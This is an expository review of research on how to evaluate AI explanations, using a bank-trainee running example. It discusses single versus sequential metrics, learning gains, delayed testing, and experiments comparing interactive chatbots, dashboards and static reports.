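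An additional explanation can also do harm. Miller reports an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger in which people predicted the grades of a student who studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week. Participants who also got irrelevant facts about the student made less extreme predictions, higher for 3 hours and lower for 31. In a later study, this *dilution effect* disappeared when the researchers said that they had chosen the information at random. People seem to assume that others tell them things for a reason. A clear but irrelevant explanation might therefore weaken what trainees had learned from A, even if it got good ratings by itself. These participants were judging a student, not an AI system, so it is unclear how large the effect would be for trainees.

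Explanations can contradict each other too, as LIME and SHAP might over the applicant's missed payment. Sokol and Flach note that Glass-Box takes its explanations directly from the decision tree, so a contradiction would indicate a flaw in the model. Methods such as LIME only approximate the model, so the fault could lie in either the model or the explanation, and users can't tell which.

### If order and history hardly matter

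All this is possible but may not make much difference in practice. Single scores may be good enough if people respond to the tenth explanation much as they would have if they had seen it first.

What people have already seen can affect how much an explanation helps them, even when the order of the explanations makes no difference. In the trainee example, trainees get 70% after seeing A and B in either order, and 85% after seeing A and C in either order, but choosing by single scores still gives the wrong pair. So if shuffling the explanations in an experiment changes nothing, this doesn't show that single scores are sufficient. To show that, researchers would have to find that each explanation adds about the same amount whatever people saw before it, or at least that the ranking of explanations stays the same.

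On a test with a maximum score, the gains from successive explanations must eventually shrink. If A raises accuracy from 50% to 70%, three explanations that each added 20 points would take trainees to 110%. The gains might shrink evenly and leave the ranking intact, as they do with chance overlap, or they might not. Only experiments that measure series of explanations can settle this. If they showed that history hardly matters for a certain system and group of users, that would be a good reason to rely on single scores for that system and group afterwards.

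### People who receive one explanation

Many people get only one explanation. An applicant refused by a bank may read its letter once and go to a different bank. A single-shot measure is right for this applicant.

Hoffman, Miller and colleagues argue that for many systems, explaining is never a "one-off". Users may want to revisit an earlier case or try made-up cases to find the system's limits. If the system continues to learn, they also need to know what has changed. Mathur and Desai add that people return to a chatbot days later and expect it to remember what they said. The need for repeated explanations applies to a loan officer who uses the bank's model every day, but not to most applicants.

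Only some users receive a series of explanations, so researchers need to say which users they are studying. Most current studies better suit the applicant with the letter. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) describes typical explanations as "one-shot, non-personalized and one-way". *Measuring the Outcome of sXAI* (Thommes, 2026) finds that most studies look at short-term outcomes and neglect how people's experiences may change.

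The usual scores aren't ideal even for that applicant. In the experiment on counterfactuals by Liedeker and colleagues, each participant rated twelve explanations, so eleven of every twelve ratings came from someone who had already rated others. Because the applicant with the letter hasn't seen any earlier explanations, researchers could use only each participant's first rating, but they would need twelve times as many participants to get the same number of ratings. They could also show that the earlier explanations made no difference, but that again requires studying the series.

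### What single scores are still needed for

Explanations need to be faithful however many of them a person sees. David's conversation with the travel assistant illustrated that a whole exchange could score highly even if its explanation were false, so someone has to check each answer against the model. But checking each answer is not enough, since Glass-Box's answers were always faithful to its decision tree and people still drew unjustified conclusions from them.

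Single-shot metrics are also cheap and easy to reproduce. Sokol and Vogt (2024) point out in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that user studies are expensive and hard to repeat with a different set-up, whereas researchers can compute an extra metric afterwards with little effort. Interactive explanations make user studies even harder to run. Sokol and Flach needed speech recognition, language processing, a speech synthesiser and a manually annotated dataset before they could show Glass-Box to anyone. For research, they recommend *Wizard of Oz* studies, in which a person secretly plays the machine.

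The number of possible series also grows quickly. iSee's 67 explainers require 67 single scores, but they form 2,211 pairs, and there are 287,430 ways to show someone three of them in a row. Nobody will test all of these on people, so researchers need a quick way to narrow them down. Keeping only the highest scorers would be a mistake, because the bank would discard C. It would be safer to use single scores to reject explanations that are unfaithful or incomprehensible, and choose among the rest according to how well they complement each other. Researchers can make part of this choice without participants. Sokol and Vogt mention existing metrics for groups of explanations, such as how diverse they are.

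A score for a series of explanations also can't show which one failed. If trainees get 70% after seeing A and B, you can't tell from the total that B was redundant. The problem is greater in a conversation, where much more can go wrong. Some people who tried Glass-Box found its voice slow or unnatural and switched to text. A satisfaction score for the whole conversation would have mixed their opinions of the voice and the explanations.

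Sokol and Vogt therefore propose testing the parts of a system separately, including the algorithm that generates the explanations, the form in which users see them and the rules of the conversation. Researchers would then test groups of parts and finally the complete system. Sokol and Vogt suggest that counterfactual algorithms would need only technical tests, because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly on people. That seems too optimistic if the value of an explanation depends on which explanations the user has already seen. B, for example, is a counterfactual that helps trainees only if they haven't seen A. A test of the complete system could detect this, so the proposal leaves room for measuring series of explanations. Sokol and Vogt also say that evaluations which account for interaction over several steps are largely missing.

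With both kinds of measurement, researchers can divide the credit between explanations. Compared with guessing, A alone raises accuracy by 20 points, C alone by 10, and the two together by 35. So A adds 20 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes after C, while C adds 10 if it comes first and 15 after A. The game theory rule behind SHAP averages the two figures for each explanation, which gives A 22.5 points and C 12.5. The same calculation for A and B gives them 11 and 9. B gets almost half the credit because trainees who saw only B would have done nearly as well as those who saw only A. A bank deciding whether to drop B should instead look at what B adds to A, which is nothing. Researchers who measure only the pair can't calculate either B's share of the credit or what it adds to A.

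### Which parts are empirical

Arithmetic shows that single scores don't determine the value of a series, since the same three scores fit every row of the table. The claim that the purpose of explanations is understanding is a judgement. The other claims are empirical. Hardly anyone would deny that understanding builds up, but it is much less clear how strongly earlier explanations affect the value of later ones, how often the highest-scoring explanations duplicate each other, and which users see enough explanations for this to matter.

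The argument shows that when people see several explanations, researchers need to measure the series as well as each explanation in it. It is not a reason to stop testing single explanations for faithfulness or clarity. It also does not show that conversations are better than static explanations, because the bank could print A and C side by side on one page.

The example also doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost in practice. A bank that chose A and B in the example would lose 15 points, but with real explanations it might lose one point or none. To measure the loss for three explanations, researchers would need seven groups of trainees: one for each explanation, one for each pair, and one that sees no explanation.

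## Learning from a series of explanations

Before a bank can compare how much its trainees learn from different sets of explanations, it has to decide what it means by learning. Suppose a trainee loan officer reviews 40 applications, each with the model's decision and an explanation. Afterwards the trainee might:

- predict the model's decisions more accurately
- judge more accurately, without the model, which applicants will repay
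- feel more confident that they understand the model or the job.

Researchers use "learning" for all three, but any of them can happen without the others. If the model is too hard on people in new jobs, a trainee who learns its rule will predict its decisions better, but will turn away good applicants if they apply it. Another trainee might feel well informed after 40 explanations and be no better at predicting the model's decisions or judging applicants.

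### Predicting the AI after 5, 10 and 15 examples

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, propose a score for how much explanations help people predict an AI system. People study K examples of the system's decisions, then predict its decisions on new cases. The score is:

Utility-K = (accuracy after K examples with explanations) / (accuracy after K examples without explanations)

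A Utility-5 of 1.2 means that people who saw explanations with their five examples were right 20% more often than people who saw the examples alone. Because the comparison group also studied examples, the score leaves out what people learn from watching the system alone. Researchers can repeat the test with more examples (K), plot the scores against K and take the area under the curve, which Colin and colleagues call Utility. In their results, it is close to a simple average of the test scores.

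The researchers recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks, each with a different image classifier. They analysed results from 723, after excluding people who failed a practice round, a quiz on the instructions or a check question. Each task had eight separate groups of about 30. Six groups saw heatmaps from six attribution methods, and a baseline group saw no explanations. The eighth group saw heatmaps of whatever stood out in the picture, which an algorithm produced without using the classifier. This group did about as well as the baseline (Utility of 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 in the three tasks), so merely having a heatmap to look at didn't help people.

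Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. They completed three of these rounds, which the paper calls "sessions", in one sitting of five to eight minutes. The test images came without explanations, because a heatmap can reveal the answer. Participants could still look at the current round's five images during the test, so they didn't have to remember them.

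In one task, the classifier labeled each photo as a husky or a wolf. The researchers had deliberately trained it on biased photos, and it went by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. It mislabeled half the images that participants saw, so someone who named the animal in each image would have predicted its answer half the time. Someone who learned the classifier's rule perfectly and used it to identify the animals would also have been wrong on half the images.

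The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with Utility-K in brackets, for the baseline and three of the six methods. Saliency marks the pixels the classifier's output is most sensitive to, Gradient-Input multiplies that sensitivity by the pixel's value, and Grad-CAM produces a coarser map from a late stage of the network.

| Group | After 5 examples | After 10 | After 15 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
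| Baseline | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 | |
| Saliency | 53.9 (0.97) | 69.6 (1.05) | 73.3 (1.17) | 1.06 |
| Gradient-Input | 65.8 (1.18) | 63.3 (0.96) | 67.9 (1.08) | 1.06 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6 (1.39) | 85.7 (1.29) | 84.1 (1.34) | 1.34 |

Gradient-Input is 12 points ahead of Saliency after five examples, but Saliency is 5 points ahead after fifteen. A researcher who stopped after the first round would have concluded that Saliency was slightly worse than no explanation and that Gradient-Input worked well. The overall score doesn't show the reversal, since both methods get 1.06. Someone choosing between them would want to know how many examples users will see, and would have to look at the scores for each round.

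The reversal could easily be due to chance. With about 30 people answering seven questions each, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of at least 9 points. Comparing six methods over three rounds also gives many chances for some pair to switch order. Neither of the two methods that switched places was significantly better than the baseline overall. Part of Saliency's rise in Utility-K comes from the baseline group, whose accuracy fell between the second and third tests. If it had stayed at 66.2%, Saliency would have ended at 1.11 instead of 1.17. Grad-CAM led in every round, so anyone who only wanted to find the best method could have stopped after the first.

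In another task, the classifier sorted leaves into two plant families that are hard for lay people to tell apart. Saliency, one of the least useful methods for huskies and wolves, was among the best here, with a Utility of 1.13. The remaining task used photos of red foxes and kit foxes from ImageNet, a large public image collection, and again the classifier was wrong about half of them. No method helped in this task, where Utility ranged from 0.90 to 1.00 and the baseline group was no more accurate after fifteen examples than after five.

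Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps tended to be less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked very similar. Faithfulness did not predict usefulness across the tasks, and the fox heatmaps were no less faithful than the others. Their explanation is that a heatmap shows which regions influenced the classifier but not what it detected there. If every heatmap highlights the ears, people still have to work out which property of the ears matters, and fifteen heatmaps may leave them as unsure as one. *CRAFT* (2022) tried to supply the missing information by showing which visual concepts a classifier had detected. In the same three tasks, these explanations beat the heatmaps for huskies and leaves, but still no method beat the baseline for foxes.

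### The same people twice, or separate groups

Hase and Bansal, by contrast, tested the same people twice. In their forward test, users studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and the true labels, then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new cases. Next, they studied the same 16 examples again with explanations and predicted the same new cases a second time. The learning gain is the change in accuracy between the two rounds. Because each person is compared with themselves, it doesn't matter if some are better at the task than others. Hase and Bansal could therefore run the study with 32 users, ten of whom came back for another method and dataset, giving 39 tests.

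Colin and colleagues object that everyone did the first round without explanations and the second round with them. By the second round, people had seen the examples twice and had already thought about every test case, so they might have improved without any explanations. Colin and colleagues also object to showing people the true labels, which aren't needed to learn what the model does and may distract them.

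The objection about order is sound, but an order effect would inflate the measured gains, and Hase and Bansal mostly found none. It matters most for their clearest positive result, the 11-point gain from LIME on tabular data. On the same data, two other methods brought gains of about 5 points and the remaining two less than 2. If a second look at the examples alone raised scores by 11 points, all five methods should have shown a similar gain. This argument is only rough, because each figure has a margin of error of 9 or 10 points.

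Separate groups may differ in skill before they see any explanations. Colin and colleagues did not test people before the first examples, so they couldn't check whether the 30 people who got Grad-CAM were already unusually good at the task. Random assignment makes a big difference between groups unlikely, but small ones are normal with 30 people. The best solution is to use separate groups and test everyone beforehand, though this takes more participants and more of their time.

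The two studies also differ in how much people had to remember. Hase and Bansal's users could not look at the examples during the forward test, and some said they struggled to retain what they had noticed. Colin and colleagues kept the latest examples available to avoid this problem. That gives a cleaner measure of whether people could work out the rule, but a loan officer who has to predict the model's decision without past cases to consult is in a situation closer to that of Hase and Bansal's users.

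### Getting better at the task itself

Most people who work with an AI system care less about predicting it than about making good decisions. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether an AI system's explanations lead to *incidental learning*, meaning knowledge that people pick up as a by-product of using the system. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient (fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate). Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. Each of the eight facts had three questions, and all 24 questions appeared in random order. The first question about a fact was a pre-test, the second came with some form of help, and the third was an unaided post-test.

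To compare people who started from different levels, the researchers used *normalised change*:

- if accuracy rose: *c* = (after − before) / (1 − before)
- if accuracy fell: *c* = (after − before) / before
- if it stayed the same: *c* = 0

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% gets 0.5, because they have achieved half of the improvement that was possible.

Every experiment included two conditions without AI. With *minimal feedback*, participants only learned whether their answer was right. With *explanation feedback*, they also read a sentence giving the relevant fact. The third condition changed from one experiment to the next, and involved a simulated AI system called the Meal Assistant:

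| Help from the Meal Assistant | Participants | Change while helped | Change at post-test | Post-test, minimal feedback | Post-test, explanation feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation before deciding | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own decision first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

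All three kinds of help led to better decisions while people had them. But people who received recommendations with explanations did no better on the post-test than those who were only told "Correct" or "Not quite". Having to commit to their own answer first made no difference, which surprised the researchers. Only the people who got an explanation without a recommendation learned more, about as much as people with explanation feedback. They read, for example, that avocados are a significant source of fat, and had to work out for themselves which meal to pick.

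No experiment directly compared explanations alone with explanations plus recommendations, so the conclusion depends on comparing different samples. The first experiment drew mostly on unpaid volunteers and the third mostly on paid workers. However, Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with only volunteers (they give the sample size as both 270 and 300) and found the same pattern, so the type of participant probably doesn't explain the difference. A more serious limitation is that the Meal Assistant was always right. If a system makes mistakes, people who learn from its explanations might learn falsehoods.

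The explanations were about food, so the experiments measured knowledge of nutrition, not of the AI system. Participants also got help with each fact only once. They saw a series of cases, but the explanations didn't build on one another. Participants might have learned a fact from a second or third explanation, even alongside a recommendation.

Evidence from medicine suggests that this is possible. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. An AI system could estimate the probability of cancer and highlight related features of the scan. In the first experiment, novices who had its help during training were more accurate afterwards, even without it. In the second, novices who had its help on earlier cases did better on later ones without it. These novices practised one skill on many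 cases, whereas participants in the nutrition study had one chance to learn each fact. That may be why a recommendation did not stop the novices from learning, although the studies differ in many other ways.

The novices seem to have learned some of the AI system's mistakes too. Those who had its help during training shared more errors with one another than those who had it only during the task. This matters when several doctors pool their opinions, because a group can't correct an error that all its members make. Testing each person separately would not reveal that their errors overlap.

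### Explanations that address a likely mistake

Gajos and Mamykina improved learning by leaving out the recommendation. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) kept the recommendation and changed the content of the explanation. Participants recommended exercise to fictional people such as Natalie, a 62-year-old retiree who does little exercise and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would suggest resistance training for her, while the AI system suggests pilates.

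A conventional explanation lists everything in favour of pilates: it is gentle enough for Natalie, suits her goals and usually takes place indoors in a group, as she prefers. Buçinca and colleagues call this *unilateral*. Their *contrastive* explanation includes only the points on which pilates and resistance training differ: resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates is better for flexibility.

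To produce such explanations, the system must guess what the user would have chosen. It scores each exercise *y* for a person *x* as **w**·**g**(*x*, *y*), where **g** is a list describing how well the exercise fits the person's fitness, goals and preferences, and **w** is the list of weights given to each kind of fit. The researchers estimated one set of weights from an exercise scientist's choices and another from lay people's choices. The system uses the expert's weights to choose its recommendation and the lay weights to predict the likely human answer. It then subtracts **g** for the likely human answer from **g** for the recommendation and multiplies each item by the expert's weight. Positive items favour the recommendation, and negative ones favour the human answer. The language model GPT-4 then turns the result into prose.

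The experiment had 628 participants in five groups. Everyone did 5 tasks unaided, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then 5 more unaided. There were seven exercises to choose from, and the simulated AI system was right in 10 of the 14 tasks. The last column shows accuracy on the final 5 tasks, adjusted for accuracy on the first 5.

| Group | Explanation | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
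| No AI | None | 32% |
| Unilateral | Reasons for the recommendation | 39% |
| Contrastive, random | Recommendation against a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrastive, after | Recommendation against the participant's own first answer | 43% |
| Contrastive, predicted | Recommendation against the likely human answer | 47% |

People who read explanations that contrasted the AI's answer with the likely human answer learned significantly more than people who read unilateral explanations. The difference was 8 percentage points, or 0.4 of a question out of five. During the 14 tasks with help, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 56% and 58%, compared with 31% for people without AI. Measuring only accuracy on those tasks would have missed the difference in learning.

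If the value of an explanation depends on what the reader already believes, a contrast with a likely mistake should teach more than a contrast with a random alternative. The results were in that direction (47% against 41%), but the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that even a random exercise was often a sensible choice. Contrasting the recommendation with the participant's own answer did not work best, though it should have, since the system no longer had to guess what the participant would answer.

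The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable than the comparisons between explanations. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20% or kept picking the same exercise, but they report doing so only for the groups with AI support. Removing the weakest participants from those groups alone would make AI support look more instructive than it was.

### Feeling that one understands

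In some questionnaires, including the XEQ Scale, people report whether they have learned something, but their answers may be a poor measure of what they can do. In the exercise experiment, how much participants learned did not correlate with how competent they felt. People who saw the AI system's criticism after giving their own answer felt less competent than people who read unilateral explanations, although they learned at least as much. Enjoyment had a very weak negative correlation with learning (*r* = −0.09).

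Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found a similar gap when people predicted an AI system's answers. They showed 28 people a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. Participants made each prediction first without seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, and then again after seeing it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

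The participants' comments suggest how this can happen. Some explanations helped because they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Others led people to abandon a correct prediction because they contained a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the new answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. A convincing explanation can make people more confident even if it doesn't help them predict the model's answers.

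How people feel still matters, because a trainee who feels incompetent may stop using the system or leave the job. But a bank can only find out whether its trainees have learned to predict the model's outputs by asking them to predict some.

### Practice, ceilings and familiar test cases

Even a proper test can mislead if researchers don't know how much people would have improved without explanations. In the husky and wolf task, the baseline group improved by 7 points just by studying examples, and in the leaf task the baseline rose from 70.1% to 78.6%. If Colin and colleagues had tested only the groups with explanations, they would have credited the heatmaps with this progress. By contrast, people who recommended exercise without AI didn't improve at all. They never found out which answers were right, so they had little to learn from.

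People can also improve at a task without AI help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people with no access to AI increased their average reward by 1.95 between the first and last phases. People who had cheap access to AI help in between gained 1.32, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weak. They also did worse without the AI afterwards than their performance with it suggested. The AI helped people solve puzzles rather than explaining an AI system, but the same problem applies to evaluating explanations. A positive learning gain does not show that the help was useful, because practice alone might have produced a bigger one.

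*Ceiling effects* distort comparisons when people are already close to the best possible score. The highest possible Utility-K depends on the baseline. After 15 examples, perfect predictions would have given a Utility-15 of 100/62.9 = 1.59 for huskies and wolves, but only 100/78.6 = 1.27 for leaves. Explanations can therefore look less useful in the leaf task because people needed less help with it.

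Normalised change partly solves this by measuring improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible. But someone who knew about avocados from the start and answers correctly both times gets 0, the same as someone who was wrong both times. In Hong and Roth's study, many new questions were almost identical to the original, so people could succeed by predicting that GPT-4 would answer the same way. Explanations can't raise accuracy much on questions like these.

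Explanations sometimes change how quickly people reach their best performance. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people played a video game with an AI teammate. All groups reached about the same level, but those who heard spoken explanations improved fastest. Most were experienced players who may have found the best strategy anyway. A test at the end would show that explanations made no difference, which is true for someone who will play for months but may not be for someone who will play only twice. The evidence is only suggestive, since the study had about 40 participants, and players without explanations tended to do slightly better overall.

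Test cases also need to differ enough from the earlier examples. Suppose the model rejected one of the trainee's 40 applicants, who wanted €15,000 after eight months in a job, and the test includes an applicant who wants €14,500 after nine months. The trainee can predict a rejection by remembering the earlier applicant, without knowing why the model rejected that person. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, makes its test questions differ from the earlier examples so that predicting the model's answers should require some understanding of how it reasons. The bank could similarly explain decisions about employed applicants and test the trainees on self-employed ones.

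*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) makes a related distinction between remembering an answer and learning a rule. Someone might remember that a certain drink works, or they might learn to ask whether a study tested the right kind of people, which is a rule they can use on any topic. To test for the rule, the paper proposes questions that nobody can answer without applying it. For example, people see several changes to a study and have to find the one that makes its participants unsuitable. Correctly judging whether the drink works wouldn't show that people had learned the rule, since they might have copied the AI's answer.

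A badly constructed test can reward a habit instead of a skill. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 289 medical students made simulated diagnoses with different kinds of AI support. The test that followed included 30 cases that depended on a hidden criterion, and the correct answer to all 30 was "positive". A student who had never discovered the criterion could have got full marks on those cases by always answering "positive".

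Researchers can use language models in place of people to reduce the expense of running enough tests to draw a learning curve. When Hong and Roth tried this, their language model agreed with people's yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can also predict the answer without using the explanation. In that case, its score is not evidence of what a person would learn from the explanation.

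### Whether the learning lasts

None of these experiments on explanations tested people again on another day. Gajos and Mamykina measured learning within a study that took about six minutes, and Buçinca and colleagues tested participants right after the last task they did with help. Both papers say that long-term effects remain unknown.

Measures of reliance can't fill this gap. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers usually measure accuracy, reliance and trust within a single session. Some studies follow people for longer, but they track whether people rely on the AI system appropriately, not whether they could manage without it. For example, two loan officers might both accept a model's good advice and reject its bad advice for a year, one by assessing every application and the other by learning to spot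 signs of uncertainty in the model's output. Their reliance scores would be identical, but only the first could carry on working if the model went offline. To tell them apart, the bank would have to see how each works without the model.

According to de Jong, features that make people stop and think may have the same weakness. An officer who reflects only when the software displays "Have you considered the alternatives?" may lose the habit of asking this unprompted. A test with the prompts switched on would not detect the change.

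Delayed tests are more common in research on chatbots that help people study or write code. These chatbots mostly explain the subject rather than themselves, so the results don't show how long people remember explanations of an AI system, but they do show what a delay can add to a test. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had programmed with AI assistance scored 41% on a quiz about the content immediately afterwards, and students without it scored 53%. The gap was the same 48 hours later, so an immediate test would have been enough to compare the groups.

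The evidence over longer periods is mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two experiments with opposite results. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant improved scores on a later unaided test, and that most of this gain remained after a week, especially for people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. Barcaui gave people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had used traditional methods. The two studies differ in more than the delay, so we can't conclude that gains turn into losses after a few weeks.

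Testing the same people several times would make it easier to tell whether they learn from explanations, but researchers would also need a comparison group. *Verification Learning Theory* mentions a month-long study in which people judged claims better during conversations with an AI system, while their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over the four weeks. The study had no comparison group, so the conversations may have weakened people's judgment, or people may have got bored.

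A delayed test must also be unaided, which is hard to guarantee if people take it at home. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared mathematics problems that ChatGPT could easily solve with problems that it couldn't. After ChatGPT's release, students' retention of the easily solved kind declined in supervised tests but appeared to improve in unsupervised ones, probably because students at home asked ChatGPT for the answers.

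*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that people who had used an AI assistant did somewhat better on follow-up questions they answered without it. Its authors avoid calling this "learning" because the questions came immediately and concerned the same problem. By this standard, Gajos and Mamykina's participants come closer to having learned something, since they applied each fact to new meals, but they too were tested within minutes.

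A bank could meet the standard by testing its trainees a month later, under supervision, on types of application they had not seen. If it wants to know whether they can still predict the model's outputs, it should also make sure that nobody has retrained the model in the meantime. Otherwise a trainee who remembers the explanations perfectly could fail the test.

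## Interaction: what changes when users choose what to ask

In nearly all the experiments on learning, the researchers chose which explanations people saw and in what order. A trainee loan officer using a chatbot makes part of that choice. After reading that a short job history counted most against an applicant, the trainee can ask what a full year in the job would have changed, or ask about the missed payment instead. Interaction here means the user's influence on which explanation comes next.

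Explanations are interactive when users can influence which ones they see. A dashboard with five tabs is interactive because people open the tabs they want, but a chatbot that gives everyone the same five explanations is not, even if it words them conversationally. Offering more explanations doesn't make them interactive either, since a bank could print several on one page.

To test whether choosing helps, researchers should give two groups the same explanations and let only one group choose among them. To test whether conversation helps, they should let both groups choose but have only one choose by talking. Most experiments change several of these things at once.

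### Picking questions or reading a report

Mindlin and colleagues came closest to testing choice alone. Their model used attributes such as age, occupation and investment outcome to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Participants could get answers to seven questions about each prediction. LIME was used to answer three of them, which were which attributes had the most impact, which had the least, and how strongly each counted. The other four were which changes would switch the prediction, which conditions would keep it the same, what would happen if only one attribute changed, and how an attribute's values are spread across the dataset.

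The interactive group chose questions from a menu and read each answer in a chat window, but they couldn't type their own questions. The static group got a report with all the answers, in the same order as the menu. They had at least as much information, but they got it all at once, so a difference between the groups could come from the pacing instead of from choosing the questions.

The experiment had three phases:

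1. In the *initial test*, participants predicted the model's output for several people, using only their intuition.
2. In the *learning phase*, they made a prediction for one person, then saw the model's prediction and the explanations. Next they predicted the output for a slightly altered version of that person, with the changes highlighted. They repeated this for a series of people.
3. In the *final test*, they returned to the people from the initial test and predicted the model's output again, without help.

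Some people's incomes are much harder to predict than others', so a simple count of right answers can mislead. Mindlin and colleagues used *item response theory*, a set of statistical models from educational testing that estimate the ability of each person and the difficulty of each question together. They chose the version with one parameter per question, in which

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

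Here θ is the person's ability and *b* is the difficulty of the question, on the same scale. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit everyone's answers.

This model is most useful when people answer different questions. If a bank tested some trainees on easy applications and others on hard ones, the model could put their scores on one scale. But when everyone answers the same questions, the one-parameter version ranks people exactly as their number of right answers does. Two people with seven right answers get the same ability estimate, even if one of them solved harder cases. Mindlin and colleagues compared the groups with a test that uses only ranks, so the correction probably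 made little difference to their result. The formula also ignores guessing, which gives the right answer about half the time on a question with two possible answers.

Of the 200 people who took part, the researchers analysed 107, with 54 in the static group and 53 in the interactive one. The groups did not differ significantly on the initial test (p = 0.27), but the interactive group did better on the final test (p = 0.004). The reported test statistic implies that a random member of the interactive group would beat a random member of the static group about 65% of the time, which is a moderate advantage. For the initial test the same calculation gives 54%, apparently in the same direction, so a small part of the gap may have been there from the start. (The p-values seem to come from one-sided tests. A two-sided test of the final scores would give about 0.008, which is still significant.)

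The 93 exclusions are a bigger worry. Mindlin and colleagues removed people who did not finish, failed attention checks or rushed. They had also added a meaningless attribute called "Work Life Balance", which the explanations always ranked last, and they removed anyone who used it to justify a prediction in the final test. Such a person may have been inattentive or may have tried and failed to learn from the explanations. The rule therefore removes some of the weakest learners from both groups, and they don't report how many people each group lost. The true difference could be larger or smaller than the one they found.

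The groups did not differ significantly in how well people felt they understood the model, in their confidence, or in their scores during the learning phase. The lack of a difference in learning-phase scores is odd, since people who end up understanding more should already score higher while learning. Perhaps the altered cases were too easy, because people had just read explanations for a very similar person. The final test required them to apply what they had learned without a new explanation. In the static group, people's initial scores partly predicted their final ones (r = 0.43), and many did not change their predictions. They may have read the report and kept their original intuitions.

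The result may not carry over to data with many numbers, which a loan officer has to deal with. The main study used mostly categories, such as types of occupation. In a pilot study with 80 computer science students, Mindlin and colleagues used medical data, and students struggled to remember numerical thresholds from one case to the next.

### What the strong learners asked

Within the interactive group, Mindlin and colleagues compared 15 people whose scores rose by at least three points with 15 whose scores did not rise. They used *process mining*, a technique businesses use to study workflows, to graph which question followed which in the dialogues.

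The strong learners asked more questions. They typically began by asking which attributes mattered most, then asked what would happen if individual attributes changed. The weak learners more often started with a single attribute and moved on to the next case sooner. In the loan example, a strong learner would find out that job history and loan size matter most, then ask about each. A weak learner might begin by asking what would happen if the applicant were five years older, learn that nothing would change, and move on to the next case.

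Users chose their own question sequences, so these results don't establish that users should start with an overview. A diligent person will probably ask more questions and also remember more of the answers. People who did badly on the initial test also had more room to improve, so the "strong" learners may include some who simply started low. Statistical adjustments can only partly solve these problems, but an experiment could solve them by telling some people to begin with the overview and others to begin with single attributes.

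That experiment would also show whether choice is necessary. If the benefit comes from a good order, a bank could print the explanations in that order in a guide for trainees.

### A chatbot or a dashboard

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested the effect of conversation more than the effect of choosing what to ask. Their 306 participants each decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, and decided again on each applicant after seeing an AI system's recommendation. The AI system was right 70% of the time.

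One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also had a dashboard with tabs for five kinds of explanation. The other three groups got the same kinds of explanation from a chatbot. One chatbot followed a script and offered buttons and menus. Another used the same script but kept referring to the three features the participant had given as reasons for their first decision. The last used GPT-4, which let people type whatever they liked and generated the wording of the explanations. Everyone with explanations could therefore choose among them, and the experiment mostly varied how they chose.

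The table shows the average results. The last two columns cover cases where the participant's first decision differed from the recommendation. Because there were only two options, either the first decision or the recommendation had to be right.

| Group | Minutes | Correct final decisions | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Kept their own answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
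| No explanation | 22 | 62% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Scripted chatbot | 52 | 67% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Scripted chatbot that refers to the user's reasons | 45 | 64% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 62 | 63% | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Explanations made people follow the AI system more, whether or not it was right. When the AI system was wrong and their first decision was correct, people with the GPT-4 chatbot abandoned that decision about nine times in ten, significantly more often than people with the dashboard. These rates are rough because the AI system was wrong in only about three tasks per person. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group would have been more accurate if it had accepted all the recommendations.

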